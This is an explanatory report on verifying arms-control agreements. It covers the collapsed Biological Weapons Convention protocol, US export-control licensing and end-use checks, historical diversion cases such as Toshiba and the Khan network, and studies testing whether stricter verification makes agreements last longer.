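Government experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help. At the BWC Special Conference in 1994, delegates generally supported a legally binding agreement and named declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important parts of it. Negotiations on a protocol that would add to the treaty began in 1995.

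By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared sites such as biodefence laboratories, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, asked for clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations at a member's request. Several disputes remained:

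- American drug companies feared for their commercial secrets. A valuable product may be a single strain of microbe, and an inspector who leaves with a few living cells could have the whole product.
- Biodefence officials worried that visitors would learn which diseases their soldiers had no protection against.
- Some developing countries wanted limits on the export controls that supplier states applied to biological equipment. They saw the controls as an obstacle to peaceful trade, while the exporters refused to give up the right to block a sale.

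On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that more work on the text could not fix it. He argued that it would put commercial and security secrets at risk without catching cheats. A cheating state would keep its weapons work out of declared sites or hide it inside a legitimate one, and visits that found nothing might then create false confidence. An American experiment supported his point about undeclared sites. In 1999 and 2000 the Pentagon's Project Bacchus tested whether a small germ plant could escape notice by building one in Nevada from parts bought on the open market. The plant made a harmless stand-in for anthrax.

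Supporters replied that nobody had promised the protocol would provide certainty. It would have given states a baseline of declared sites and a right to ask questions, and a state that cheated would have had to keep up a cover story in front of specialists. British officials had held practice inspections in the 1990s, some at pharmaceutical sites, and reported that managed access could protect secrets. The United States supported nuclear safeguards and chemical inspections, which also start from declarations.

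The United States objected more strongly to the random visits than to the investigations, which could have reached undeclared sites. But an investigation would have needed a government willing to make an accusation. No government has used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which suggests that few would have been willing.

The two industries also had different incentives. American chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for it. As Revill and colleagues point out, members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so companies stood to lose business if their government stayed out. Drug companies faced no such loss if their government stayed out of the protocol.

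The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them. According to Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), they could have continued under a different rule, as several delegates wanted at the time. Guthrie has covered the treaty's meetings since 2006.

### Voluntary forms and another attempt

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had one regular source of information since 1987. Each year they are supposed to submit forms on their high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The Soviet Union submitted these forms while running its biological weapons programme.

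In 2024, a record 113 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) submitted their confidence-building forms, and 108 had done so by 12 September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). The record is about 60 per cent of the 189 members. The unit collects the forms, but it has only four staff positions and no power to inspect. The forms are widely thought to contain too little information for judging compliance, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that states restrict access to many of the forms and that few people analyse them.

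In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda. According to CBW Events (2024), the group's chairman noted that nobody had formally considered verification since 2001 and that the members had not studied its technical side since 1993. The group has 60 working days over four years and also decides by consensus.

The working group hoped to finish in December 2025 but had agreed on only about half of its draft report. The members' annual meeting that followed dealt only with procedure, as it has since 2022, because Russia objects to the rules on how observers take part. In February 2026 delegates raised the agreed share to 75 per cent. They still disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or whether voluntary ones could also help, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*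 (2026).

By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent of the text had formal or provisional agreement, but the members are further from having inspectors than this figure suggests. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the agreed wording on verification mainly lists topics for a future working group to discuss, such as prohibited activities, quantities of germs and toxins, and equipment. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally binding" and that Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. The long-running dispute over export controls was also unresolved.

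Agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the members reject the report as a whole. They have one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Two surviving bans

A treaty can last without its members complying. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, has been in force for 51 years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, for 29. The Soviet Union, a founding member of the biological treaty, broke it on an industrial scale for most of its first two decades, and the treaty survived partly because nobody could prove the violation. The chemical treaty has also survived Syria's chemical attacks.

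Revill and colleagues conclude that serious breaches of treaties on weapons of mass destruction are rare, but some breaches are easier to find than others. Chemical attacks leave victims and traces that the OPCW's laboratories can examine, while a secret biological weapons programme may leave neither.

Routine checks did not expose the worst breach of either treaty. The inspectorate made more difference after an incident. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison used in Salisbury in less than six weeks, whereas Moscow took 13 years to admit what had killed people in Sverdlovsk.

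## How do export controls check where dual-use goods end up?

The best evidence about Iraq's biological weapons came from the companies that had sold Iraq growth medium. Export controls let governments collect such evidence before a sale and block the sale if it looks suspicious. None of the regimes that coordinate these controls has an inspectorate like the IAEA's or the OPCW's. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each government applies those lists to its own exporters through its own laws, licensing office and customs service.

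### Shared lists, national licences

The United States and its allies agreed in late 1949 to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris the next year. They wanted to keep Western military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. CoCom grew to 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto the request.

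Later regimes dealt with particular kinds of weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows suppliers to sell nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to make it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. In 1971, 15 states began meeting in Vienna to discuss this rule (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group the following year, and it now also covers dual-use goods. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used imported chemicals to make poison gas.

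| Regime | Started | Members | What its lists cover | Russia a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 and the EU | Chemicals, germs and toxins, and equipment for making them | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Yes |
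| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | Yes |

Of the four export-control regimes, China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. All four decide by consensus, and their lists bind members politically but not legally, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Australia Group (2026) stresses that its participants keep sovereign control over licensing and judge the risks for themselves.

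Members also tell each other which sales they have refused. In the nuclear, chemical and missile regimes, a government is expected to consult the member that refused a sale before approving essentially the same one. Otherwise the buyer could try one supplier after another. Wassenaar members report refusals too, but they can approve a sale that another member has refused and notify the others afterwards. Many governments outside the regimes use the published lists in their own laws.

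### One machine tool, from order to inspection

Suppose a company in Ohio receives an order for a five-axis milling machine from a pump maker in Thailand. The machine moves the cutting tool and the workpiece along or around five axes at once, so it can shape complicated curved surfaces. Pump makers need this ability, and so do makers of missile parts or submarine propellers.

The company first classifies the machine. The US Commerce Control List gives each kind of restricted item a classification number (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). For a machine tool, the number depends on details such as how many axes it can control at once and how precisely it returns to a position. The strictest entries cover machines that repeat a position to within roughly a thousandth of a millimetre. The exporter normally classifies the machine itself, so a dishonest one can describe it as a simpler model.

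The buyer then signs an end-user statement giving the machine's address and purpose, and promises not to resell it without permission. The company screens the names and addresses in the deal against government lists of suspect parties. It should also watch for warning signs, such as a buyer who doesn't want the usual installation and training, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder.

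If the machine needs a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls. The Bureau consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and can ask for a pre-licence check, in which an officer visits the buyer before anything ships. It handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In July 2026, the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the Bureau had stopped issuing licences on time.

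A licence often carries conditions, such as keeping the machine at the stated address. Some manufacturers fit a sensor that disables the machine if somebody moves it, and the machine stays disabled until the manufacturer unlocks it. When the machine leaves the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration that includes the licence number, and customs officers can compare the declaration with the cargo.

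Some months later the Bureau may choose the machine for a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist in the United States picks the shipment, collects the invoice, shipping papers and licence from the exporter, and notifies the foreign government or the company. An export control officer, usually posted at an American embassy, visits the factory to find the machine and see what it is making. The officer recommends one of three ratings:

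- Favourable: the buyer is using the machine as the licence requires.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation, such as a different user or purpose.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company or let the officer in.

After an unfavourable check, the specialist must open a lead for investigators and put the buyer on an internal watch list, so that officials look harder at future applications. After an unverified check, the buyer goes on the watch list and may also go on the public Unverified List, which makes it harder for American companies to ship to it. Since October 2022 the Bureau has set deadlines for cases where a government blocks a visit. If the check has not happened after 60 days, the Bureau can put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can put the company on the Entity List. Companies on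 the Entity List need a licence for most American goods and seldom get one.

These penalties affect the buyer's next order but do not bring the machine back, and prosecution is slow. The Bureau opened 290 cases connected with Russia or Belarus during the two years the auditors studied and had closed only seven, because a case generally takes four or five years.

### Unlisted goods and know-how

A weapons programme can also use ordinary goods that appear on no list. Governments therefore have catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item if the exporter knows, or has been warned by officials, that the buyer will use it in a forbidden programme. For example, an American company can sell a standard vacuum pump to a food factory without a licence, but it needs a licence if it knows the customer is building centrifuges.

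Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s showed the need for catch-all rules. Its agents ordered electrical inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British company whose products had ordinary industrial uses. The first shipments were legal, and Britain tightened its controls afterwards. Catch-all rules work only when somebody recognises what the order is for. An exporter who asks no questions may not find out, although American rules do not accept "wilful blindness" as a defence.

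Know-how is even harder to check. Export controls cover blueprints, technical advice and some software, which people can email, store on a foreign server or explain over the phone. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), in *Export Control*, note that border checks do not work for these intangible transfers, so governments depend more on outreach to companies and on the companies' own compliance. The United States also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. An officer can visit a milling machine and read its serial number, but finding a drawing where it belongs does not show whether the buyer has copied it.

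### How many buyers receive a visit?

The Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Only 54 of them took place before shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks.

During 2022 and 2023 the Bureau had only 11 such officers and one analyst in ten locations, with help from agents who flew out from the United States. By the time of its budget request for 2027, it had 25 officers abroad and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. Divided among 25 officers, the 2025 workload would be about 65 checks each. Funded positions across the whole Bureau rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

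Checks in China and Hong Kong are the best documented. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares the number of post-shipment visits there with all American exports to the two places:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 | 18,600 |
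| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 | 10,300 |

Visits nearly quadrupled in 2023, the first year of the 60-day rule. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably also helped. The last column makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports, such as farm produce, need no licence. The Bureau made this objection to a similar comparison in the Russia audit. The auditors replied that the Bureau still had no systematic way to decide how many checks were enough.

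Officials also had no systematic way of choosing which shipments to check. Most of the specialists who picked checks related to Russia and Belarus did not say they used the Bureau's written priorities, and one had not heard of them. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. All of them searched shipping records largely by hand, and none prepared a risk assessment.

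In 2022 and 2023 officers carried out 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, many of them on companies elsewhere that might pass goods on. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. They found signs of a violation in under 6 per cent of the checks and could not tell in another 14 per cent. The Bureau counts both groups as bad results and argues that the combined share, almost 20 per cent, shows that its targeting works. None of these percentages applies to exports as a whole, because the specialists chose suspicious cases and did not all choose them in the same way.

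Random sampling would give a better estimate of diversion, but it would not protect exports as well as it protected New START. If 1 per cent of shipments were diverted, 174 random checks would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one. But catching one buyer would reveal little about the others, since each decides separately whether to cheat. A few hidden warheads hardly mattered under New START, whereas a handful of machine tools might be all that a weapons programme needs. Officials therefore have to target their visits, which makes inconsistent targeting a serious weakness.

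The follow-up was weak too. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, specialists failed to put 15 parties on the watch list and added 19 others only when the auditors asked. Listing one party took 706 days. In the China audit, 99 of 642 checks had stayed open in the Bureau's system for months or years, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Managers learned of this from the auditors. The Bureau accepted both recommendations in the China audit and four of the six in the Russia audit. It refused to set a quota for checks on high-risk shipments, arguing that this would encourage hurried visits.

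### Propellers for Soviet submarines

In CoCom's best-known failure, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four large nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut large ship propellers with very smooth, exact blades. Such propellers make a submarine quieter and so harder for sonar to find.

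CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but the sellers told their governments that the equipment was a simpler type that the rules allowed. Officials in Tokyo and Oslo relied on the paperwork, and no CoCom inspector could visit Leningrad to check what had arrived.

An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal exposed the sale by writing to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. American officials kept pressing, and in 1987 Japanese police arrested two of the company's executives. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, and the US Congress restricted imports from Toshiba Machine.

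The military damage remains disputed. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines much quieter. But some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, and a spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker had already told Moscow how easily its submarines could be heard. The propellers probably contributed to quieting that was already under way.

### The Khan network

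Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop uranium centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from many Western suppliers and assembled the machines itself. Companies selling valves or tubing often had no reason to suspect the goods were for a bomb, but some that had reason to suspect it sold them anyway.

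From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. They moved much of the work to countries with weak export controls. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and the parts travelled through Dubai. The factory's owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. At the time, Malaysia belonged to none of the supplier regimes and had no comprehensive law on exports of dual-use goods.

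American and British intelligence had been following the network for several years. In October 2003 Italian authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

In April 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to maintain adequate export controls. This addressed the network's use of countries outside the regimes, at least on paper. But routine licensing and end-use visits had not exposed the network, just as they had not exposed the Toshiba scheme. An informant revealed the Toshiba scheme, and intelligence services uncovered the network.

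### From a shared adversary to a Russian veto

CoCom closed at the end of March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Western governments wanted to help Russia buy high technology. The 17 members had begun negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their national controls in place during the talks, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They agreed to create the new body, also called the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995.

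Russia was among the 33 founding states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. CoCom's members had agreed on an adversary and could veto one another's sales to it. Wassenaar has no named adversary, and its members cannot veto one another's sales, but any of them can block a change to the control lists.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this power against several proposed additions. It has an incentive to do so because EU sanctions prohibit sales to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list. Each item that Wassenaar adds would pass into that list and widen the embargo. Russia has also held up new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

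The deadlock is only partial, since members can still agree to clarify entries or to relax controls on goods that have become commonplace. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records changes to entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of some underwater lighting. In the EU's 2026 list, for example, many of the changes that came from the regimes raise the control thresholds for industrial products such as lasers and batteries. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, was able to tighten its controls on machines that make DNA.

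Several EU governments responded to the veto with their own national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that the lists may differ in wording and coverage. EU law reduces this problem a little by allowing one member state to require a licence for goods on another's list once the European Commission has published it. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains this rule and reports that the Commission most recently published the lists together in July 2026.

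The Commission needed a legal argument for a single EU list, because it may amend the list only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or in treaties. On 23 May 2025 all 27 governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treats these commitments as sufficient, even though Wassenaar had not adopted them. From November 2025 the EU list had a new "500 series", which included quantum computers and very powerful chips. Britain added similar entries a month later, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

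The EU used this method again in 2026. Member states accepted a second set of commitments in April, and the new entries took effect on 20 November. The entries cover data-centre chips, more chipmaking equipment and some goods outside the chip industry, such as technology for gas turbine compressors, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The European Commission is seeking to extend its power to amend the list for another five years, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

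This restores a common list within the EU, but countries that copy the Wassenaar list into their own law will not pick up the new controls. A buyer refused in Germany may therefore find a seller in a country that never adopted them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the regimes as under significant strain in 2025, but notes that no state made a serious effort to dismantle them.

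### Is delay a failure?

Critics argue that export controls only delay a determined state. Pakistan had enriched uranium for a bomb by about the mid-1980s, despite years of efforts to stop its purchases, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Controls also cost the supplier sales, and a refused customer may develop the product at home and later compete with the supplier. Cremean warns that overzealous controls can disrupt supply chains and harm relations with allies.

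Supporters of export controls say that delay is their purpose. A government can use the extra years to negotiate, prepare defences or improve its own technology. The buyer's plans may also change. If a government has a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning its programme, a five-year delay gives a 23 per cent chance that it stops before it succeeds, and a ten-year delay gives 40 per cent. Libya began buying from Khan's network in the 1990s and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Controls were only one reason, since Libya also lacked engineers, but the long search for parts gave the intelligence services time to find the network.

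Whether it is worth delaying a rival's access to a technology depends partly on how fast the technology improves and whether foreign producers can supply it instead. If a supplier releases a better generation of a product every three years, a control that holds a rival back by six years leaves it two generations behind. If the technology hardly changes, the rival eventually catches up. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials who want to control an emerging technology to consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect American development, and how well it would limit the technology's spread abroad.

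Export controls also need less checking if the goal is to delay a weapons programme rather than to stop every diversion, which a few thousand visits a year could not ensure. Much of the delay comes before any officer makes a visit, because the licence requirement forces the programme to use front companies, pay more and accept parts that may not fit.

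## Do agreements with stronger verification last longer?

Most agreements with the strictest checks have ended, while several with hardly any checks are more than 50 years old. New START, whose inspectors could look inside a missile and count its warheads, lasted 15 years, and CoCom lasted 44 without any inspectors of its own. This does not prove that inspections shorten an agreement's life, because governments tend to demand strict inspections from the rivals they trust least, and agreements between such rivals are fragile anyway. Nobody has yet separated the effect of inspections from the effect of distrust.

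### Twelve regimes compared

The table below adds three treaties to this comparison. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside coastal waters. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Soviet bloc signed in 1990, capped their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. Treaty ages run to December 2026.

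| Regime | Kind | In force | Years of working checks | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Preventive | 1961 to now (65 years) | Over 60, by members' own observers | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mixed | 1970 to now (56) | Over 50, though not in every country | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Seabed Treaty | Preventive | 1972 to now (54) | No inspectorate; members may observe one another | In force |
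| Biological Weapons Convention | Preventive | 1975 to now (51) | None | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mixed | 1997 to now (29) | 29, at declared sites | In force |
| CoCom | Mixed | 1950–1994 (44) | No joint checks | Members closed it after the Cold War |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Regulatory | 1972–2002 (30) | 30, by satellite | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Preventive | 1988–2019 (31) | 13 of inspections | The United States withdrew over a Russian missile |
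| CFE Treaty | Regulatory | 1992–2023 (31) | 15 of inspections in Russia | Russia left and NATO members suspended it |
| START I | Regulatory | 1994–2009 (15) | 15 | Expired |
| New START | Regulatory | 2011–2026 (15) | 9 of inspections | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Regulatory | 2016–2025 (10) | 5 of full access | Collapsed after the United States left |

In the table, preventive treaties seem to last much longer than regulatory agreements. Three of the four preventive treaties are still in force after more than 50 years, while all five regulatory agreements have ended or stopped working. But the table is not a random sample, and every regulatory agreement in it bound governments that saw each other as adversaries.

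The Anti-Ballistic Missile, CFE and INF treaties allow a fairer comparison because all three restricted the forces of Moscow and its Western rivals, and none had an end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile and CFE treaties were regulatory and lasted 30 and 31 years. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile and lasted 31. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but the kind of regime made no visible difference among them.

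Inspections often stopped well before the agreement did. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned, 18 years before the United States withdrew. Russia stopped accepting CFE inspections in December 2007 but formally remained a member for another 16 years. Together, the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty, New START and the Iran deal were in force for about 87 years, but inspectors had the access the agreements provided for during only about 42 of them. Satellite monitoring continued in the remaining years, but the agreements' legal dates still overstate how long inspectors had that access by about a factor of two.

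### Scoring how strict the checks are

To test whether agreements with stricter verification last longer, researchers first need to measure strictness. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms-control agreements since 1817, built at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026 the centre held a two-day online research sprint in which more than 20 teams worked with the data, according to its *AMC Data*. The short essays that came out of the sprint are useful first attempts rather than finished studies.

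*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements by their level of oversight. At the top level, inspectors have a right of access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the bottom level, which has no oversight.

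Tefera and colleagues also found that states concluded 17 new agreements with inspections of this kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. These figures exclude continuing work under older agreements. Throughout the 2000s, inspectors kept working under the nuclear and chemical treaties, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol spread to many more countries. The count of zero for the 2000s also depends on how the team treated agreements that rely on an existing inspectorate. For example, the 2006 treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

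The team explains the decline by saying that strict verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. This is hard to reconcile with Vaynman's argument that states insist on the most intensive monitoring when they had expected the rival to cheat.

A second team, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They graded each agreement on six features:

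- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- whether the text provides for national technical means (a lower weight)

The choice of weights affects the ranking. Suppose the last two features have a weight of 1.0 each, so that all six weights add up to 9. If two treaties differ only in that an international agency inspects under one and the rival government inspects under the other, the agency's treaty can score at most 11 points more (1 ÷ 9). If independence had a weight of 2.0, the gap could be 20 points (2 ÷ 10). Low weights for independence therefore favour treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had no outside inspectors.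 Miars and colleagues provide an online tool where users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

The next table shows the agreements' ages alongside the scores the essay reports. It includes the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

| Agreement | Score | Years in force | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | 15 | Ended |
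| New START | 56.84 | 15 | Ended |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | 31 | Ended |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | 10 | Ended |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | 24 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | 51 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | 65 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | 54 | In force |

The four agreements with the highest verification scores lasted about 18 years on average, while the three with the lowest have lasted 57 years on average so far. But Miars and colleagues chose these eight agreements because they were extreme or surprising, so the selection exaggerates the contrast. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention do not fit the pattern, since inspectors have worked under both for decades and both are still in force.

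The scores are based on what an agreement provides for, so New START has the same score for 2019, when inspectors were visiting Russian bases, as for 2024, when they were not. The Antarctic Treaty's score is hard to explain. Its leading members can send observers to any station on the continent at any time, which is about as much access as any treaty has granted, yet the treaty scores lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

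Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand thorough checks from the other. That explanation fits three of the four highest-scoring agreements but not the Iran deal, under which Iran accepted inspections and the other parties accepted none.

### Statistical tests of longevity

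*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, examines which features of agreements are associated with lasting longer. From a list of 48 agreements proposed since 1945, Budlong studied the 29 that had entered into force, and counted those that had lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. Budlong recorded whether each agreement had a body for settling disputes, any verification provisions, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a mechanism for transferring technology. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification provisions.

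The thesis uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small sets of cases that looks for combinations of features that occur with an outcome. A feature is sufficient if every case that has it shows the outcome, and necessary if no case shows the outcome without it. Budlong concluded that a lack of verification was sufficient but not necessary for an agreement to last. In the final formula, an agreement lasts if it has a dispute body, lacks verification, or includes a nuclear-armed state.

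This result depends on a single case. The formula "has a dispute body, or lacks verification, or includes a nuclear-armed state" fits all of the 29 agreements except Mongolia's status as a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which has verification but no dispute body and no nuclear-armed member. The formula therefore amounts to a finding that agreements unlike Mongolia's last longer than Mongolia's. Mongolia's status dates from 2000, so it could not have passed 24 years when Budlong wrote in 2021, though it has since.

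Budlong's appendix discusses seven agreements that fell short of the mark for duration, each because it started late. By the thesis's count, none of them had collapsed. The data omitted agreements that collapsed early, such as the Iran deal and the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea. The thesis therefore mostly compares older agreements with newer ones, and cannot show why agreements break down.

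Some of Budlong's coding choices also matter:

- An agreement that relied only on satellites counted as verified, just like one with inspectors inside missile bases. A yes-or-no code can't test whether stronger verification makes a difference.
- If a later agreement replaced an earlier one, the earlier one counted as still in force. START I was therefore long-lived, although it expired after 15 years and New START took effect more than a year later.
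- A dispute body counted if it existed on paper. New START had one, but Russia's withdrawal from cooperation in 2023 covered the treaty's consultations as well as its inspections, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) notes.

Budlong acknowledges most of these limits, warns that the method cannot show that a lack of verification makes agreements last longer, and recommends a hazard model for future work. Such a model estimates the chance that an agreement will end in a given year if it has survived until then. An agreement that is 20 years old and still in force counts as having lasted at least 20 years, so the researcher doesn't have to classify it as short-lived.

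Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, used this approach to answer a different question. American presidents can make a binding international agreement as a treaty, which needs two thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which doesn't. Nyarko asked whether treaties last longer. An earlier draft by Nyarko covers 7,966 American agreements on all subjects from 1982 to 2012, of which 5 per cent were treaties, and takes an agreement as ended when the State Department dropped it from its annual list. The main model is

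h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βT + other factors)

Here h(t) is the chance that an agreement ends in year t, h₀(t) is the baseline chance for an agreement of that age, and T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. The other factors include the subject, the partner country, the president and his support in the Senate. A negative β means treaties are less likely to end than executive agreements.

Nyarko ran the model separately for presidents with strong and weak Senate support. In any given year, a treaty was about 69 per cent less likely to end than a comparable executive agreement under presidents with strong support (β = −1.17), and about 73 per cent less likely under those with weak support (β = −1.32). Over the whole period, a typical agreement had about a 15 per cent chance of ending if it was a treaty and 50 per cent if it was an executive agreement. The published version found the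 same pattern when it compared treaties with executive agreements that Congress had authorised.

Nyarko's explanation is that a treaty takes more political effort from a president, so presidents use one when they mean to keep the promise. If so, presidents may be choosing treaties for agreements that would have lasted anyway, and the treaty form itself may not make them more durable. Likewise, inspections may be more common in agreements that would have lasted without them.

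The study offers little direct evidence about arms control, because it did not measure verification and only 1 per cent of the defence agreements in it were treaties. The Iran deal does fit its pattern. According to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026), another essay from the Uppsala sprint, the negotiators designed the deal as a political agreement that did not need Senate approval, and the next president left it. But presidents also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved.

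Lippert's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Leiden University, 2025), comes closer to the subject. Lippert measured how much power the parties to 19 agreements restricting conventional forces in Europe after 1918 gave to a treaty body or international organisation. Each agreement was scored on nine features, worth up to one point each, such as the body's right to monitor, to inspect on site and to judge compliance. Lippert also graded each agreement as a failure (0), a partial success (0.5) or a success (1), based on how long it lasted and whether the parties went to war over the issue it covered.

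Agreements with more powerful monitoring bodies did somewhat better, but the link was weak. Differences in delegated power account for about 12 per cent of the variation in success (r² = 0.12), and with only 19 cases, a link of that size could easily be chance. The result also depends heavily on the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were supposed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They had one of the most powerful monitoring bodies and failed. Without them, r² rises to 0.27. Lippert rightly keeps them in, because weakening the correlation is not a reason to exclude a case.

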